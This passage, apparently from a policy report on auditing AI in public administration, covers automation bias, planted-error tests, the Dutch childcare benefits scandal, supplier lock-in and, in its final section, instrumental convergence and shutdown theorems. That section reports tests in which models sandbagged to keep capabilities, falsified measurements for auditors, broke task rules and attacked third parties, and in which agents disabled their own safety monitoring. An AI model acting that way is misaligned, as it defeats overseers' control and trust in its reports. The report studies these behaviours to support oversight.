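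Caseworkers also ignored good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. The problem was therefore more that they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones than that they generally trusted the suggestions too much.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers one reason why findings on automation bias differ so much. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own work, and these included all four that found no bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task,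 the interface and accountability.

But the Los Angeles participants were professionals, and wrong suggestions still halved their accuracy, plausibly because they had no easy way to check. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, whereas the Dutch participants had the contrary evidence in front of them. Similarly, according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An examiner should therefore be most concerned about tools whose errors an official could find only by redoing the work.

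### Forty thousand claims

An invented example shows how little time there may be for that work. A benefits authority receives 40,000 claims, 800 of them from people who are not entitled to the money. A tool flags 4,000 claims for review, including 640 of those 800.

| | Wrong claims | Valid claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640 | 3,360 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 35,840 | 36,000 |
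| Total | 800 | 39,200 | 40,000 |

The tool catches 80 per cent of the wrong claims, and a claim it flags is eight times as likely to be wrong as the average claim. But valid claims far outnumber wrong ones, so 3,360 of the 4,000 flagged claimants, or 84 per cent, are innocent. A flag therefore justifies investigating a claim, but not refusing it.

Ten officers have 120 hours each to review the 4,000 flagged files, or 18 minutes a file. If a careful review takes 45 minutes, they can carefully review only 1,600 files, which leaves 2,400, or 60 per cent, without one. If the officers refuse all 2,400 claims, about 2,000 innocent people lose their benefit. If they pay them all, they let through about 380 wrong claims. Either way, no officer has really decided these claims. Careful review of every flagged file would take 25 officers. The authority could instead set the tool to flag only 1,600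 claims, but it would then miss more of the wrong ones.

An examiner would naturally start with the override rate, the share of outputs that officers reject, but can interpret it only against a benchmark of how often the outputs are wrong. Officers who judged every flagged claim correctly would clear 84 per cent of them. If they cleared only 10 per cent of the 4,000 flagged claims, they upheld 3,600 flags, of which at most 640 could be right, so they refused at least 2,960 valid claims. With a different tool, whose flags were right 98 per cent of the time, officers who cleared only 2 per cent could be doing excellent work. The benchmark has to come from files that someone has examined in full without relying on the flag.

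Time per file is easier to obtain, because most case systems record when an officer opens and closes a file. Caputo suggests random audits to find approvals that come too fast for the reviewer to have checked anything. The examiner should ask for the whole distribution as well as the average, because an average of 18 minutes could come from a few files that took two hours and a majority that took three minutes. More time does not guarantee better review, so this measure can identify files that the officer had no time to check, but it can't establish that the other files were checked well.

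The examiner should also check what an officer sees on the screen. An officer who sees only a red flag and a generated summary cannot notice evidence that the summary left out. Even an officer with the full file sees only one case. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, points out that a reviewer at the end of the chain cannot see the goals and trade-offs that others fixed in the system's design. In the example, someone chose a threshold at which 84 per cent of flagged claimants are innocent. Telling the officers this figure would take almost no effort and would give them a reason to doubt each flag.

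The rules for disagreeing with the system also matter. The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist for auditing AI systems, calls for authorities to log each override with the reasons for it. The log is useful, but if officers have to write reasons only when they disagree, agreeing is quicker. An authority can avoid this by asking for a short reason in both cases. The checklist also calls for manageable caseloads and for reviewers with the authority and independence to challenge the system. Interviews can show whether managers question officers whose override rates are unusually high.

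The most direct test is to plant errors. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. In the example, the examiner could take 50 claims known to be valid, add false flags and mix them into the ordinary work. If the officers clear 30 of the 50, they catch 60 per cent of the false flags. At that rate they would refuse about 1,340 of the 3,360 innocent claimants. Fifty files give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 per cent. Even at 72 per cent, the officers would wrongly refuse more than 900 claimants. The examiner has to intercept the planted cases before anyone suffers a real refusal. Planting wrong claims without a flag would also test for errors of omission.

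### Does requiring human review make things worse?

Many laws require a person to review the output but do not require any of these tests. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents on the subject. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining precisely what counts as meaningful.

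Green argues that these policies rest on an ability most people do not have. He cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges regularly rejected recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

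Green's second argument is that requiring human review can do harm by legitimising flawed tools. Few legislatures would allow the tool in the example to refuse benefits by itself if they knew that 84 per cent of the people it flags are innocent. The same tool looks like a responsible aid once an officer has to sign each refusal. The authority can then adopt it without fixing it, and can blame the officer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an authority to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed review works, and to obtain public approval before using it. These requirements would rule out some tools, whatever kind of review the authority proposed.

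The evidence for the first argument is not consistent enough to support the second. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff caught many of a risk tool's errors. His survey also predates the widespread use of language models in government, although the Los Angeles experiment suggests that these models have not removed the problem.

Others reply that authorities can design better reviews and measure whether they work. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they must make their own decision before seeing the machine's. In the benefits example, officers could record a provisional view of the claim before seeing the flag. This would take more time per file, so the authority might have to reserve it for the claims with the most at stake.

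Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI moves discretion around within an authority without abolishing it. In Valencia, Spain, a system called SALER warns civil servants about possible irregularities in public purchasing, and they decide what each warning means. Danish job-placement staff can accept or reject a prediction that someone will stay unemployed for a long time. These cases show that a tool can leave room for judgement, but they provide little evidence of how often staff use that judgement to correct errors.

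Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that American law already requires agencies to test the AI systems they use. They say an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They cite the tax authority's long record of evaluating its telephone helpline, including the machine assistance it later added, as proof that a large agency with limited money can do this. An automated system in Michigan shows what can happen without evaluation. It accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment-benefit fraud, and 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong.

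Ho and colleagues also stress that unaided officials make many mistakes. In 2023, nearly half of US agencies' refusals of food assistance were improper or came without adequate notice. A tool could improve on that even with imperfect review. The right comparison is therefore between officials with the tool and officials without it, which an authority can make by randomly assigning some cases to each group.

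This reply answers the claim that review cannot work, but not most of Green's case against existing laws. Both sides want evidence about how people and software perform together, and merely requiring a human signature does not produce it. A better law would make use of a tool conditional on results from tests with planted errors or a comparable trial. If an authority cannot show that its reviewers catch a reasonable share of the tool's mistakes, a court or auditor should treat the tool as the decision-maker.

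### Agencies that cannot staff the review

Some officials now doubt that government can afford human review. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (K. Sophie Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, FedScoop, 2026). He was talking about AI tasks and agents in general, not about benefit claims. He said that agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and that an agency should let them run without a person only if it has a strong risk-management framework and monitors its networks continuously.

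Officials from other agencies took different positions at the same event. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported human involvement and said someone who gives a gun to a child remains responsible for the consequences. An official at the National Institutes of Health described building controls on data and spending into the systems that run AI. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers how they may and may not use AI tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously.

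Rojas's conditions suit an agent that maintains computer systems, because network monitoring can reveal that it has opened a database it does not need. They would not catch a wrongful benefit refusal, which looks like ordinary network traffic. An authority that is short of reviewers can reduce the harm by automating only favourable decisions, if the law permits it. In the example, 99.6 per cent of the 36,000 unflagged claims are valid. Paying all 36,000 automatically would result in 160 wrong payments but would not deny anyone a benefit, and officers could spend all their time on the flagged files.

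## Checking whether the system's role has grown

A test with planted errors measures how much influence a system has today, but not whether that influence has grown. *Governing with AI* (Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues) reports that Spanish police followed the risk score of a tool against gender-based violence in 95 per cent of cases instead of treating it as one input among several. That figure also does not show whether the police relied on the score this heavily from the start. To find out whether a system has outgrown its assigned role, an examiner needs figures from at least two dates and the document that first defined the role.

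A tool with no aims of its own can gain influence even if its code stays the same, because the staff, data or contract around it can change. Niu (2026) draws on the history of imperial China to describe one form of this, "chancellorization", in which formal authority stays in place but the practical capacity to govern moves into the administrative machinery. Niu adds that AI support can make failures less visible to the public even when they are no less likely, so an examiner cannot rely on complaints to reveal the change.

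### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how Dutch student grants changed over several decades. At first, officials decided each application personally and often knew the student. They had wide discretion and sometimes used it badly. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Officials gave one girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

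Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. But automating one step required standard inputs from the step before it, so fixed categories gradually replaced judgement. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail, the computer decided alone unless a student objected. By the late 1990s students were entering their own data, and the remaining staff mostly designed, linked and maintained systems.

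Discretion had passed to software designers and the lawyers who advised them, because someone still had to turn vague legal terms into code. An administrative court later rejected the designers' translation of the rules on travel expenses. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every student until someone corrects it, rather than only the cases of one caseworker. According to Bovens and Zouridis, politicians approved the budgets and amendments along the way, but nobody explicitly debated the change as a whole.

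In contrast, the legislature removed discretion in their other case, traffic fines. Before 1990 a prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. A new law replaced this individual judgement with fixed fines, which a computer issued from camera data. An examiner should therefore ask whether lawmakers abolished a choice or whether designers are now making it.

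Machine learning extends this shift to less routine work. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, use the term artificial discretion for cases where AI supports or automates the exercise of administrative discretion. Their examples of consequential discretionary decisions include placing a child in foster care and granting a small-business loan. A system's designers choose the outcome it predicts, the past cases it uses and the score at which officials act. Each choice may look like a technical setting, but it can affect people as much as a rule would.

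The examiner can pick a disputed term in the statute and ask who decided what the system treats as meeting it, when, and in which document. If the only record is a software ticket that no lawyer or policy official approved, discretion has probably moved to the system's designers. Another sign is that officials can no longer record an outcome they used to reach, because the screen does not list it.

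### Reuse for another purpose

Collecting data and building a tool are expensive, but reusing them costs little. Suppose a benefits office builds a score to find claimants who may need help with their forms. A fraud team notices that confused claimants also make more errors and starts using the score to choose whom to investigate. The software is unchanged, but a false alarm that once led to an unnecessary phone call now leads to an investigation. The tests that justified using the score to offer help provide little evidence that it is suitable for selecting people to investigate.

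Reuse can also change the meaning of a rule. The Dutch student-grant system took income data from the tax authority, which saved students from supplying the data again. Bovens and Zouridis point out that it is then more efficient to use the same income data for both purposes. A definition of income written for taxation could therefore determine who receives a grant, although the legislature never considered that effect.

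In the Slovak eKasa case, the tax authority reused cash-register data to score businesses. The Dutch tax authority did something similar with nationality. It had a legitimate reason to know whether a parent applying for childcare benefit was Dutch, because foreign applicants needed lawful residence. But the Dutch data protection authority found that it also used nationality as an indicator in a risk system and in fraud investigations, neither of which required it. The tax authority also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have deleted in January 2014, and in May 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people.

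Access logs are the best evidence here. The examiner can list every team and program that reads the data or the score and compare that list with the purposes in the original authorisation. A user that no document mentions, or a sudden rise in queries from another department, is a clear warning sign.

### Outputs that become training data

A model can also gain influence when engineers retrain it on the results of checks that it or biased officials selected. Suppose an authority receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups, and 5 per cent of each group's claims are wrong. Officials check random samples of 2,000 claims from group A and only 500 from group B.

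| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Files checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong claims found | 100 | 25 |
| Found per claim received | 1% | 0.25% |
| Found per file checked | 5% | 5% |

If engineers train a model on all 20,000 claims and treat every unchecked file as correct, group A looks four times as risky as group B. The model then sends more of group A's files for checking, officials find more errors there, and those errors add to the apparent evidence against group A used to train the next version. People outside the authority may take the growing number of detected errors as proof that the model works.

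In this example, the engineers could avoid the distortion by training only on checked files. That would not help if officials judged group A more harshly, because the recorded errors would also be unreliable. The examiner should ask which checks produced the training data and compare errors per file checked across groups. If officials check one group four times as often but find errors at the same rate, the results do not justify the extra checks. A random sample, reviewed by officials who cannot see the score or the claimant's group, provides a benchmark that the loop has not affected.

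### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known suspected feedback loop comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Between 2005 and 2019 it falsely accused 26,000 families of fraud, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. Many lost their homes or jobs. Parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of the costs often had to repay a whole year's allowance. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, accepted this until October 2019.

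From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model used nationality as an input.

The feedback loop is an inference. The model plausibly learned from officials' own targeting of certain nationalities, but proving this would require the training records and the reasons for the checks that produced them. How much of the harm the model caused is also unknown. It cannot have caused accusations made before 2013, and the repayment rule could ruin a family regardless of how officials had selected its file.

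The number of victims is uncertain. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a Dutch government statement, says that 69,000 people came forward and that the state recognised over 43,000 as victims. But the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) attributes this to seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos. If NRC is right, at most about 23,000 of the recognised parents were victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) says that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money.

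The confusion arose partly because the government had not checked its own records. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* describes a family that received over €690,000 because the government assumed it had stopped their allowance without warning. A court later found that the tax authority had repeatedly written to the family to ask for proof of entitlement. Government auditors did not examine the register of letters until 2025, when they found it accurate and complete. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning and expects to appeal.

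In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found violations of basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised the tax authority, the legislature and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned the following month. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. A state commission developed a discrimination test for public bodies, but the interior minister has kept it voluntary.

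The government is still compensating parents. By March 2026 it had assessed every recognised parent and paid them more than €40,000 on average. About 19,000 had applied for additional damages, but only 3,300 had received them. Some 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route. In September the responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, warned that the government might miss its target for the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that the foundation handling most of the claims completes about 300 a month and needs to reach 675.

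The courts disagree about whether to impose penalty payments for the delays. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on actual damages had stalled completely, and it stopped imposing the payments because they no longer made the authority decide faster. A district court refused to follow this ruling because without penalty payments parents would have no way to enforce a judgment. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*, the district court still imposes €50 for each day of delay, up to €15,000.

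The government sent parliament a bill in October to clarify the steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities, as Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*. The government also plans to abolish the childcare allowance and pay childcare providers directly from January 2029. According to IamExpat's *Childcare in the Netherlands set to become more affordable in 2027*, parents would then no longer risk having to repay the allowance, but parliament has yet to approve the plan.

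### When an authority can no longer stop using the tool

The Dutch tax authority could at least have switched off its own risk model. An authority that has lost its experienced staff, or never obtained the necessary rights from a supplier, may not have that option.

Losing staff can look like success, because the same office handles more cases with fewer people. *Ready or Not, AI Government Is Already Here* (Ruehl, 2026) reports that the US General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, has cut nearly 40 per cent of its staff since October 2024 and plans to automate a million work hours a year. That is roughly 500 full-time jobs. The agency will be dependent on the software if too few of the remaining staff can still do the work and recognise a wrong result.

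Contracts create another kind of dependence. Régis and colleagues say that many governments lack the bargaining power to obtain audit rights or prevent lock-in, and often have to rely on the supplier's own assessment of its product. The supplier can then unintentionally affect how officials apply the law. Suppose a department uses a language model to summarise medical evidence in disability claims. The supplier replaces the model, and the new version leaves out more of what claimants say about pain. The regulations and the officials have not changed, but fewer claims now reach the required score. Nobody in the department chose this, but it has a similar effect to a stricter rule.

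An authority can detect such a change by running a few hundred closed files through the old and new versions and comparing the results. To do that, it needs notice of the update, temporary access to both versions and permission to test them. The contract should guarantee all three, and the examiner should ask for the results of the last comparison.

*Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law* (Huck, 2026) reports that German authorities depend mainly on American platforms to run AI. These platforms come under the CLOUD Act, a US law that can require providers to hand over data even when they store it abroad. In March 2026 the government's catalogue listed 265 AI systems in German administration, and the federal government began operating agents in 17 municipalities. Huck fears that authorities may be unable to reconstruct the grounds for their decisions. The CLOUD Act mainly threatens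 confidentiality. Reconstruction is more at risk from suppliers, which may control the logs or retire the model version used in a disputed decision. Huck does not show that this has happened.

### Can the authority assess, reverse and contest?

Economists and political scientists study such dependence with principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent but cannot fully observe or control how the agent does it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies the theory to AI. A human agent may neglect a task out of self-interest. Software has no such motive, but biased data or a badly defined goal can still make its results differ from what the authority wanted.

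Their account leads to three practical tests:

- **Assessability:** The examiner picks ten decisions and asks the staff to explain them without calling the supplier.
- **Dependency:** The office works without the tool for a week. Few authorities rehearse this, and real failures can last longer. Régis and colleagues describe a fire at a South Korean government data centre in 2025 that disabled 647 systems and cut off essential services for weeks.
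- **Contestability:** The examiner follows several objections from start to finish and records whether a person with the power to change the result looked at each one.

Wuttke and colleagues call the underlying danger "failure by success". Early savings encourage an authority to expand its use of AI, and the expansion makes the system harder to understand, replace or challenge.

They tested how the public reacts to these risks in a UK survey experiment, with 1,198 participants in the final analysis. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one on tax, one on welfare and one on bail. The researchers randomly varied the descriptions. In one version human officials did the work, and in another AI did it quickly and cheaply. The other three versions described the same benefits of AI, but each added a problem with assessability, dependency or contestability.

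When participants read only about the benefits, their average trust in government was 3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21 for the human version, but their sense of losing control also rose by 0.36 points. It rose much more when they also read about a problem, from 4.14 in the human version to 5.36 when AI decisions were hard to contest and 5.43 in each of the other two problem versions. The share of participants who felt a loss of control was 45.4 per cent in the human version and 81.6 per cent in the dependency version. In all three problem versions, trust was lower than in the human version, and between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

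The experiment shows that people can welcome faster service and still feel that they have less control. Its descriptions were hypothetical, so it does not show that authorities actually lose control. The descriptions were also quite loaded, and the dependency version of the tax description, for instance, included mass layoffs, systematic errors that nobody could trace and expert warnings of danger. Participants may have reacted to these details more than to dependency itself. No version described human officials whose decisions were equally hard to understand or challenge, so the study cannot establish how much of the reaction was specific to AI.

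### When automation narrows discretion

Human officials can be arbitrary too, and automation can sometimes bring practice closer to the written law. A program that calculates student grants is not influenced by seeing an applicant arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Young and colleagues add that AI could reduce differences between officials, the effects of fatigue, and corruption. Daly points to a Brazilian customs system that explains why it has identified a particular risk, whereas many tax authorities give no such explanation.

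This view holds best where the statute fixes the result, the authority can verify the facts, the program covers the whole decision and people outside the authority can inspect the coded rules. In those conditions automation removes opportunities for favouritism, and a court can correct a mistake for everyone at once. The worry about hidden discretion is stronger where the law uses open terms or requires officials to weigh interests, because someone must make those choices before the program can run. It is also stronger for systems that learn from past decisions, since they may reproduce the prejudice that automation was supposed to remove.

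Clear rules can also be too rigid. Bovens and Zouridis warned in 2002 that applying a rule perfectly could be unjust in unusual cases, and they recommended hardship clauses, which let officials depart from the rule. An examiner can count how often officials use such a clause. If a scheme makes 500,000 decisions a year and records no exceptions, claimants with unusual circumstances are probably not reaching anyone who can help them.

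## Testing whether the system itself seeks power

The tools in the last section gained influence because people relied on them more, reused them or lost the means to replace them. An AI agent might also gain or keep power through its own actions, for example by using a password its task does not require or by working around an order to stop. Power-seeking in this sense is behaviour, so an examiner can look for it without deciding whether software has desires.

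### Why many goals favour staying switched on

Suppose a council gives an agent the goal of clearing 10,000 housing claims. If someone switches it off after 6,000, 4,000 remain, so staying on serves the goal even though nobody has told the agent to value its own operation. More computing capacity and access to the tax authority's income records would speed up the work. The same would be true if the goal were to find fraud or answer letters.

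The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put this argument in general form in 2008, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some means are useful for so many goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The argument assumes that an agent compares the results of different actions and can affect whether it stays on, but not that it is malicious or fears death.

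Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. For the housing claims, it seems good enough to say that a step promotes the goal if it makes clearing the backlog more likely. It is much less clear that extra access would promote a vaguer goal, such as serving residents well.

### A theorem about shutdown

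Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a value. An optimal agent always acts so as to collect the most reward. The researchers define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

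POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over many reward functions, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

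Suppose, for example, that shutdown leads to one end state and staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If the values of all four are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each end state is equally likely to have the highest value. Staying on is therefore best three times out of four. If it offered 99 end states instead of three, it would be best 99 times out of 100.

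If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state is worth an average of 0.5, and the best of the other three states is worth an average of 0.75. These averages are the POWER values of being shut down and of staying on.

The theorem does not depend on random draws. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in only six, so staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For any starting values and any given end state, at least as many reshufflings of the values make it best to end up elsewhere as make it best to remain in that state. Because an agent cannot leave shutdown, avoiding it is best for most reshufflings.

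"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates this tendency with the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies at once reaches a single "game over" screen, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover optimal agents in finite environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal and most real tasks involve information the agent cannot see. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

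### From possible goals to trained systems

Developers try to train systems that do what people want, including stopping when told, rather than picking goals at random. In the small case, suppose training fixes the value of shutdown at 0.9 while the other three values still fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Staying on is then best only if at least one of the three exceeds 0.9, which happens in about 27 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9³) instead of 75 per cent.

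But if the same agent gains access to more systems and can reach 20 end states, the figure rises to 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). These numbers are invented, and the values of real outcomes would not be independent. Still, the example suggests that the access an authority gives an agent can matter as much as its training.

Making shutdown very attractive creates a different problem, because the agent then has a reason to get itself switched off. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even to their own disadvantage. The theorems support the worry about shutdown, but Thornley also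 means them to guide the search for a design that avoids the problem.

Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines: that power would help with many goals, and that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent might likewise place enough weight on staying within its permissions to leave a useful password alone.

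Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a closed network of 30 harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep. If the three useful states remain and values are drawn as before, the agent would do best to enter the network in 30 cases out of 33. The designers would have solved the shutdown problem with a trick. But if a clever agent would see that the 30 states are practically the same, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

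This is a good reason not to read "three out of four" as a forecast. It weakens the informal argument less, because an agent switched off after 6,000 claims fails to clear the backlog no matter how we count the states.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would still lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents would tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The housing agent, for instance, may need officials who can answer its questions. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the claim about desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right,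 an agent may have less reason to resist retraining than Bostrom's thesis implies.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) responds to the objection that real systems are not optimal. It extends the earlier result to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those whose choices would change to suit a different goal if someone gave them one. This covers any procedure that chooses according to the expected value of the outcomes, even if it often chooses badly. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, the result still describes tendencies across possible goals, so an examiner cannot use it to predict what one particular agent will do.

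*The Veto Variable* describes work by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that answers the objection about trained goals. They considered only goals that an agent could have learned in training, and argued that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown when it meets a new situation. But Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise their reward at all, which would limit how far theorems about reward functions apply to them.

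The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases a broader argument on how developers build and sell AI. In Thorstad's summary, Carlsmith argues that there will be strong incentives to build capable agents, that it will be much harder to build agents with the right aims than agents with wrong aims that still look attractive to deploy, and that some of these agents with wrong aims will seek power over people. Experiments with simple systems show how training can produce a wrong aim. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

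Thorstad replies that language models understand instructions far better than such simple systems do. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can state a limit correctly and still break it, as some of the 2026 tests below show.

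Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A public authority has to worry about much smaller things, such as an agent opening tax records without permission, which breaches the principle of legality even if the agent does nothing worse. The critics' arguments about catastrophe therefore offer little reassurance about ordinary breaches of access rules.

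### What models have done in tests

Several tests since 2025 bear on these smaller breaches, although each measured something slightly different. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Training the models to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting reduced the rate from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests for OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini. Covert actions are not in themselves power-seeking, but they would make it harder to detect.

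According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, but in some tests it gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation. In others it deliberately performed badly to avoid having its capabilities removed. The second behaviour fits the definition of power-seeking better, because the model acted to keep its capabilities.

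Apollo Research also found that the goals in a model's instructions, especially strongly worded ones, significantly influenced how much it deceived. A council that tells an agent its only goal is to clear the backlog may therefore add to the risk.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules in simulated systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to. The share of runs in which they did so ranged from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

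Much of this cheating consisted of looking up answers online, which saves effort but gives the model no lasting access. Models also attacked systems outside the exercise, which is more relevant to power-seeking. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and attributed much of the difference in rates to how developers had trained the models. An authority therefore cannot assume that a weaker, cheaper agent is safer. It also cannot rely on the agent's own account of its behaviour, because when AISI asked the models about what they had done, they described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

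In another simulation, AISI tested whether models given a limited security task would attack third parties outside the task's scope. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra often identified the task's limits correctly in its written reasoning before going beyond them. This weakens the claim that a model which understands an instruction will follow it.

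The behaviour became much rarer when the researchers told Astra that anything they had not listed was out of scope. This suggests that some of it came from unclear limits, which an authority can clarify with almost no effort. Results also varied with the setting. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 everyday programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol.

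In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. AISI suspended its highest-risk tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the actions occurred in a small number of runs, and AISI resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing the design of its tests.

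Such problems also occur outside hacking tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two incidents in October 2026 in which agents doing ordinary programming work for OpenAI weakened the company's monitoring. One agent did so after interpreting an instruction not to send messages more broadly than intended.

None of this evidence shows that a model had a lasting aim of gaining power. In most cases, the forbidden step was a way to finish the assigned task. But that is to be expected under the instrumental argument, in which power is a means to other goals. On this evidence, an authority has good reason to expect occasional breaches from capable agents, but much less reason to expect a system that steadily accumulates control.

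### How far to trust a clean test

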